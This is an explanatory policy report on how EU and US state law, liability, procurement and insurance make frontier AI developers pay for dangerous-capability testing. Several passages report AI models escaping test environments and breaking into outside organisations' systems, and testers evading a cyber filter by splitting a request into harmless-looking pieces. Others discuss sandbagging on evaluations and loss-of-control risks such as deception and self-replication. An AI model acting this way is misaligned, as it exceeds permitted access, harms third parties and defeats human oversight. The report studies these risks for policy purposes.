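# How Regulation, Liability, Procurement and Insurance Make AI Developers Pay for Dangerous-Capability Testing

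## Dangerous-capability testing and what it means to price a risk

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause mass harm. Companies run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The tests usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to carry out AI research on its own. Some developers also test whether a model could deceive the people supervising it. A worrying result can lead a developer to hold a model back, limit who may use it, or add misuse safeguards, which stop users from getting dangerous help.

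For several years, developers tested for dangerous capabilities voluntarily. Regulators, courts, government buyers and insurers can now make developers pay for skipping these tests, though how much depends heavily on the risk.

### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, went through the full sequence of tests. Anthropic published the results in the model's *System Card* (2026), which covers everything from early snapshots to the decision on release.

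Anthropic tested several snapshots saved at different points in training, along with a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses a question about viruses scores zero on it even if it knows the answer, so testers would have learned little about ability from a version with those safeguards. The company also looked for misalignment, meaning aims or behavior its developer did not intend. Before giving staff wide access to an early version on February 24, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had not done with any earlier model.

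The cheapest tests are automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer scores. On virology questions that include images, Mythos Preview scored 0.574, while human experts average 0.221. On two long tasks about acquiring a dangerous virus, it scored 0.81 and 0.94, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that would both slip past the screening of gene-synthesis companies and assemble properly, because it could achieve either one but not reliably both.

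SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds several of these benchmarks, says in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that a score is usually a lower bound on what a model can do, because a determined user with better tools can get more out of it than a standard test run does. Leaked answers in the training data can inflate scores, however, and the essay acknowledges that the link between scores and real harm is poorly understood. Benchmarks work best for ruling a danger out, because a model that lacks the basic knowledge, after a serious effort to draw it out, probably cannot help a weapon-maker much. Mythos Preview had passed too many of them to be ruled safe in this way.

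Anthropic used expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker and judge how useful the model is to them. More than a dozen experts in fields such as virology and biosecurity rated it from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. The experts complained of over-engineered plans and misplaced confidence. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a signal that a model could help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. For new weapons, with effects far beyond COVID-19, the signal is a 4 from at least a third of the experts.

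An uplift study compares how well groups of people do a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without a model's help. Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, against 6.6 for the ten who used an older model, and did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The groups were small, and a written protocol is far from a working virus. A laboratory study would provide stronger evidence, but it costs millions of dollars, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a benchmark. SecureBio expects researchers to repeat such a study perhaps yearly, not for every release,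 and considers only one of the laboratory studies done so far large enough.

Cyber exercises are easier to make realistic because the target is a computer. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and on a simulated corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Taking over the simulated network requires 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the result is better evidence about poorly protected companies than about well-guarded ones. AISI later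 found that a newer version of the model finished that network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had previously solved, in 3 of 10.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry's own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes three arguments that developers use tests like these to support. The first is that a new model is weaker than one already judged safe. The second is that it lacks a particular skill that experts think a novice would need help with to build a weapon. The third is that people who rehearse a large part of an attack with the model's help do no better than people without it. The first argument requires little more than benchmarks and is enough for most less capable models. It did not work for Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of Anthropic's earlier models.

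Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but its testing had shown that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Largely for that reason, the company did not make the model generally available. It gave access to a limited group of partners that maintain important software, for defensive work only. According to a footnote in the Anthropic card, the company's safety framework, which the card calls voluntary, did not require these limits.

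### What follows a worrying result

Withholding a model forever is an expensive safeguard. By September Anthropic was selling a successor in two forms with identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

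Fable's cyber filter has two stages. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that looks cyber-related. A separate language model then examines the flagged exchanges and helps decide which to block. On most products, a blocked request goes to an older, weaker model. For biology, the company also rewards outsiders who find ways around the filter and secures the model's weights against theft.

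Safeguards need testing too. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests attacking Fable 5.1, and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the crucial steps. Filters also block legitimate work, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company cut the earlier Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August because this happened too often. A developer that tests honestly may therefore have to turn away paying customers.

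### The voluntary period

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models for biological, cyber and other risks before release, partly through outside experts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which state what capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a set threshold. By April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum had listed frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

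No company faced a fine for breaking these promises, and each remained free to rewrite its own framework. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons covered any model able to "significantly help" capable groups make such weapons. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic admitted that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally, and said it would probably revise it. By September the threshold required that a model "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but Anthropic wrote, interpreted and changed a test that it had to pass itself. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November release, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the newest model falls short of the threshold but asked what score would have crossed it.

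Developers now use much of this voluntary practice to comply with the law. Anthropic now has a compliance framework, separate from its own policy, for California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, and it uses outside testers under that framework.

### Why a developer left to itself tests too little

A developer pays the full cost of a test, including staff, computing time, and any safeguards that a bad result makes necessary. Testing also delays its release by weeks while a rival ships. If the test prevents a catastrophe, most of the people it saves are outside the company. Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and they expect a firm to spend too little on preventing it.

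Let *T* be the full cost of testing and acting on the result, *p* the amount by which this lowers the probability of a disaster, *H* the total harm the disaster would do, and *s* the share of that harm the developer would bear. Society gains from the test when *p* × *H* is larger than *T*, but the developer gains only when *s* × *p* × *H* is larger than *T*. Suppose, for illustration, that testing costs $3 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. The test is then worth $10 million to society. If the developer would bear 5% of the harm, the test is worth only $500,000 to the developer, and a company that considers only its own finances would skip it. To change that decision, the expected penalty for skipping the test (the sanction multiplied by the probability that it is imposed) would have to exceed $2.5 million. If the chance of being caught and fined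 is one in four, the fine would have to exceed $10 million.

Outside parties have already been harmed, though on a small scale. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes how a Claude model reached the internet during cyber tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The testing itself caused the harm in these incidents, so a developer can also spend too little on making its tests safe.

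Developers also have an incentive to score low on dangerous-capability tests when a high score triggers costly obligations. SecureBio warns that a company could suppress a model's performance on the test while the underlying capability keeps growing.

The externality argument implies that developers will test too little, especially when studies are slow and expensive or a competitor is about to release. It still allows for substantial testing, because reputation, nervous corporate customers and the prospect of regulation all lead a company to treat more of the potential harm as its own. Developers do test at length, and Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos Preview when its own policy did not require it to. But Anthropic does not seem to think goodwill is enough. In the Mythos Preview system card, it calls it "alarming" that the industry is heading for superhuman systems without stronger mechanisms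 to ensure safety.

### Four questions and four channels

A risk is priced when a developer that neglects it faces an expected cost in fines, damages, premiums, lost sales or delay. Whether a given risk has a meaningful price depends on the answers to four questions.

1. *Is the risk named in a duty or contract?* An official can enforce a requirement to test for help with biological weapons. A promise to act responsibly gives nobody much to enforce.
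2. *Does anyone outside the company check?* Third-party assessors, outside bodies that test a model or examine a developer's safety claims, vary in how independent they are. A later report by the Frontier Model Forum separates those who confirm the developer's work, those who test by their own methods and those who simply lend expertise, and notes that few organisations can do the job rigorously. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research under an unpaid agreement. It wrote the first draft of the published summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.
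3. *Does neglect bring a consequence?* Someone must be able to impose a fine, award damages, refuse a sale or raise a premium, and be willing to do it.
4. *Is the consequence large beside the cost of testing?* A company can treat a small fine as a fee for moving faster.

The answers multiply more than they add. A huge fine for neglecting a risk that nobody checks comes to almost nothing in expectation.

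Regulation, liability, procurement and insurance can each impose such a cost. Governments can require testing or disclosure and fine developers that do not comply. Courts can order developers to compensate people their models have harmed, and skipped tests can serve as evidence of carelessness. Government agencies can refuse to buy from developers that do not meet their conditions. Insurers can charge more, or refuse cover, when a developer cannot show that it is controlling its risks.

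Fines, refused sales and insurance premiums can affect a developer before anyone is hurt, but they depend on an official or underwriter who can tell a good test from a poor one in advance. Courts award damages only after harm, when they have the facts of an actual injury, but the victims must still show that the harm would not have happened without the model. That could be very hard after a biological attack. SecureBio expects the first attackers to be people who were nearly capable without AI, and notes that investigations of earlier bioweapon attacks took years. A court also cannot collect more than a company owns, so a developer has little financial reason to worry about the part of a catastrophe that exceeds its assets. If an insurer agrees to cover the loss, insurance can make the developer pay some of this cost earlier, through a yearly premium based on the chance of future damages.

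## The European Union's testing duty and how it is enforced

In the European Union, the AI Office is responsible for judging the quality of developers' tests. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand a developer's test records, examine the model, have it taken off the market and fine the company.

The AI Act, a law in force since August 2024, briefly states a binding duty for developers. A much longer code of practice describes one way to fulfil it. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still fulfil the duty.

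### The binding duty

Article 55 of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces, applies to any company that provides a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The company must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

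Article 55's wording is broad. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The article itself does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, set a pass mark, or require an outside tester. A developer that ran no tests would plainly break it, but its wording alone would give an official little basis for punishing weak tests.

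Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the testing duty covers models with "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these once its training has used more than 10^25 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips running continuously, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would pass that number in about twelve days.

Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model's capabilities show it poses no such risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This matters for small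 models that match larger ones through better training methods. The Commission can also change the threshold.

The Commission may need to change the threshold, now 10^25 operations, above which these duties apply. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would owe the duties. In their joint statement of July 2025, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, most of them well behind the best. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, to give companies a quick way to contest it, or to say openly that it would enforce the rules only for risks at the frontier.

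The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to make older ones comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act also exempts research by excluding from its definition of a general-purpose model any model that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing it on the market. Much dangerous-capability testing happens in that period, and the outcome of the first serious enforcement dispute depends on this exemption.

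### Who signed the code, and what refusal changes

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the third concerns dangerous capabilities, and it applies only to models with systemic risk.

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it made the same promises on testing as OpenAI but had to show by other means that it met the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

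A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by Article 55 and faces the same maximum fine. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply, while other companies must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta could therefore design its own testing program, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that the program was good enough. Officials would probably compare it with the code, since they have no other text as detailed.

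A company that signs the code can still face enforcement. Under Article 55, a company that complies with a formal European standard is legally presumed to have met its duty, so far as the standard covers it, but the article creates no such presumption for following the code. Signing does earn a company some credit, because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. It also gives officials a list of specific promises to check.

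### What signatories promise to do

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page has the full text, which covers a model from early training to years after release. Readers will recognize most of it from the tests on Mythos Preview.

#### The framework

A signatory must first write a safety framework that states at which points in training it will run lighter, mostly automated tests, which levels of risk it recognises, and what safeguards each level requires. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

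Companies may still rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did with its threshold for new biological weapons. Under the code, they must record how and why they changed the text and send the new version to the AI Office. They must also review the framework every twelve months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests it no longer works.

#### Identifying risks

The code then makes up for the vagueness of Article 55. Every signatory has to examine four named risks:

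- *CBRN*: the model makes it significantly easier to carry out a CBRN attack, or makes such an attack worse. Accidents count too.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The code lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding flaws and writing exploits automatically.
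- *Harmful manipulation*: the model distorts the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion or deception.

The mandatory list includes both loss of control and biological weapons, although tests for loss of control are less mature. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, using a long list of examples that includes major accidents and concentration of power, and write scenarios for each risk they find.

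#### Evaluation

Before release, the company fully assesses each risk. It gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could happen, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate", with an explanation, instead of a number.

The rules on testing itself are stricter. Tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration as well as fixed questions. The code gives benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies as examples but doesn't require any particular one. Testers must try as hard to draw out the model's abilities as the attackers in the company's own scenarios would. They must also use techniques that reduce the chance of the model deceiving them, for instance by deliberately underperforming. These last two rules guard against the understated scores that SecureBio warns about.

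Even good testers will find little without time and access, so the code also covers resources. Evaluation teams should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power to repeat their runs, and enough time. The code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. Testing for that long is a particular burden for a company rushing to release. If a company's case for release depends on its safeguards, it must also test those safeguards by attacking them.

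#### The decision to proceed

A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. For the four named risks, it must define measurable levels based on what the model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin in case testers missed an ability or users get around a safeguard. If the risks are too high, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess it again.

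The company defines the levels and decides whether the model has reached them. Officials can challenge both choices later, but the code contains no score at which a model fails.

#### Safeguards and security

The code lets the developer choose its safeguards. Filters, refusal training and access limited to vetted users all qualify if they hold up under attack. To prevent theft of the model, the developer must name the attackers it intends to resist, including insiders and outside criminals. The code defines the outside criminals as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the developer. A model is exempt from the security measures if it is weaker than one that anybody can download, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

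The code treats models themselves as possible insider threats, so signatories must also isolate them, for example in sandboxes, to stop them from copying themselves to outside systems.

#### The model report

The company reports all of this to the AI Office, explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report includes every test result that helps an official understand the risks, along with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples are useful because a summary score can hide a broken test or a model that kept refusing to answer, and a reader who sees the raw exchanges has some chance of noticing.

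The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full version up to 15 business days later. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. The EU therefore relies on reporting and later correction, whereas a new medicine must be licensed before it is sold. A company generally updates the reports on its most capable models every six months. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

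#### Outside evaluators

Signatories must also have qualified outsiders test the model. These evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company, and the company must not control their conclusions. It must give them the same kind of access, time and resources as its internal team. After release, the company must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, and it may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

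There are two exceptions to outside testing before release. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially raise it. The earlier model must normally have been through the full process, but a model on the market before the code was published in July 2025 also qualifies, unless there is reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception suits small updates and cheaper versions, but not a model with a large gain in capability, such as Mythos Preview.

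The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to find any. The company must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must treat the missing tests as an added uncertainty when it decides whether to release the model. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so a company could invoke this exception honestly, but it could also invoke it after making an offer that no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office would see the company's justification in the model report, though perhaps only after release.

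#### Incident reports

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. It runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of a model's weights | 5 days |
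| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report has to identify the root cause, including any safeguard that failed. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

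### From a letter to a fine

The European Commission's mildest formal power, under *Article 91*, is to request the documents that Article 55 obliges a company to keep, plus anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and must warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Requests to signatories can cover tests from many years earlier, because they must keep detailed descriptions of their tests for at least ten years after release.

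Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can also test a model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can bring in independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If the office has people able to use this power, the system does not have to rely entirely on companies' own accounts.

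*Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, governs corrective measures. It lets the Commission request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but not with Article 55. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". On a strict reading, it therefore cannot simply tell a company to run the tests it skipped. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, supports a broader reading. In the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it describes requests for appropriate measures as a way to enforce providers' obligations generally. A court may eventually have to decide how much the omission of Article 55 matters.

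The same article allows the Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". If the model is widely used, the company loses its European sales of that model while the measure lasts. During talks with the AI Office, a company can offer to fix the problem. The Commission may then make the offer binding and close the matter, which would probably suit both sides in many cases.

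The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover would risk up to €600 million. A start-up with hardly any sales would still risk up to €15 million. These fines may or may not outweigh the profit from an earlier release.

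To fine a company, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that tested carefully and still missed a danger would therefore have a defence. The same maximum fine applies to breaking the Act's rules, refusing to provide information, denying access to a model and ignoring a corrective measure, so a company cannot lower the maximum by hiding a bad result. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

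The Commission does not have to use these powers in sequence. It can investigate a systemic risk without first finding a company's documents inadequate, and it can fine a company for breaking Article 55 without first requesting a corrective measure.

### What the Omnibus delayed

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed a large part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or credit. For example, some organisations must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. This duty was due to start in August 2026 but now applies from December 2, 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the Commission's original proposal set August 2028 as the latest start date.

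The Omnibus did not change the testing rules for the most capable models. The Commission's online edition of the Act, current to July 27, 2026, labels passages that the Omnibus added or changed, and the articles on classification, information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines have no such labels. The enforcement powers also began on the date planned a year earlier.

### The first four months

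According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the unit that would use the powers had 36 people when they took effect. The drafters of the safety chapter had asked for 100 in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. If their estimate of 5 to 15 companies is right, the unit has between two and seven people per company, and each company may release several models a year. The drafters also worried about the quality of staff. They urged the Commission to follow Britain's AISI, which has no regulation to enforce but had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying more than the government usually does and recruiting faster.

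The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. He thinks the office now expects companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or complied in another way.

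Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wrote to AI developers to ask how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies. Some developers received no letter because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright.

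The escapes from test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July led the Commission to take a harsher tone. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in response to specific incidents.

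In October the Commission sent both companies requests about the escapes. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company has since changed its risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern loss of control more directly than anything in the August requests that Virkkunen described.

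On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company or imposed corrective measures.

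*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The models escaped during tests, and the Act exempts research before release. If the exemption applies, a developer could run a dangerous test carelessly without incurring any obligation to the AI Office under Article 55.

Several points favour the Commission. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that the rules can apply to a model used only inside a company if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was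 Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the exemption would be hard to apply to it, because the exemption covers models before they go on the market.

Both companies had promised in the code to manage risks throughout development and to isolate their models. But a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of the law, so if the Act does not cover a model in testing, the Commission could not fine them for breaking those promises alone.

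In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called on the Commission to use its full range of measures, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also argued that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission's public steps so far have consisted of questions, which test whether a company can describe its safety work. Officials would need to use their power to examine a model to find out whether the description is true.

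## What California, New York and Illinois require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and the laws of New York and Illinois build on California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework of its own design, and the state can sue a developer that does not follow its framework. The law does not prescribe any tests, whereas the European code of practice describes how hard signatories must test and roughly how long that should take. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, seven months before the European Commission could enforce Article 55.

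### Which developers SB 53 covers

California's law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so the ten thousand chips that would pass the EU's in about twelve days would need almost four months to pass California's.

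Most of SB 53's testing duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller frontier developer must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the section on penalties covers only large developers. A well-funded laboratory with few sales could therefore release one of the world's most capable models without testing it for dangerous capabilities and owe no fine under the law.

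The Legislature's stated reason was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It acknowledged that those companies' models may pose catastrophic risks later and that new legislation may then be needed. Revenue indicates which companies can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor guide to how capable their models are. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Only the Legislature can make those changes, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself.

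### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
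- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form outside an AI model. An uplift study helps in judging the last exclusion, because its internet-only group gives some idea of what people could have done without the model.

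California's definition clearly covers help with biological weapons and loss of control. But it arguably excludes cyberattacks in which a criminal gang directs a model through every stage, however much damage they do, because the gang is supervising the model. Hackers who use models as tools are among the main reasons companies test for cyber skills. California's list also has no equivalent of the European code's "harmful manipulation", and the single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up through thousands of small frauds.

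### What a developer must publish and report

#### The framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies based on them, how it uses third-party assessors, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it.

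The company must address every topic, but it decides how much to promise on each. A framework could arguably satisfy the text by describing occasional conversations with outside experts as the company's approach to third-party assessment. The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

#### The transparency report

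A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the company did to follow its framework. A system card like the one for Mythos Preview can serve as the report. The duty applies even if the developer releases the model only to a few partners for their own use, but not if it gives outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

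The public gets more information from this than from the European system, where most of a model report goes only to the AI Office, but the state gets less. California officials don't receive sample transcripts that would let them spot a broken test. Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

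#### Internal use

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

SB 53 covers a company's internal use of a model before release. Whether the EU's AI Act does is disputed, because a company may be able to argue that the Act does not apply to research before release. A model that staff use to write the company's code can do damage long before any customer sees it. But SB 53 does not define "internal use", so a company might argue that a model still being tested is not yet in use.

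#### Incidents

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, whereas the European code requires a report on theft of weights even if nobody is hurt. California also counts harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An intrusion like the one OpenAI's models made at Hugging Face in July would probably require a report only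 if it met the deception clause.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined.

#### Whistleblowers

The state receives summaries of tests, so it would often need an insider to reveal that a test never took place. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing staff who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Protected staff can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with its directors every quarter.

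An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The weak point is that these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who hears about a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

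#### Penalties

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the penalty clause in California's legal code. A large developer risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty. The text does not specify how to count violations when a company releases several models after breaking the same promise, which could greatly affect the total. Penalties of this size seem unlikely to change a large company's behavior.

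SB 53 gives no agency the power to examine a model or order a company to withdraw it, as the European Commission can.

### The duty to follow one's own framework

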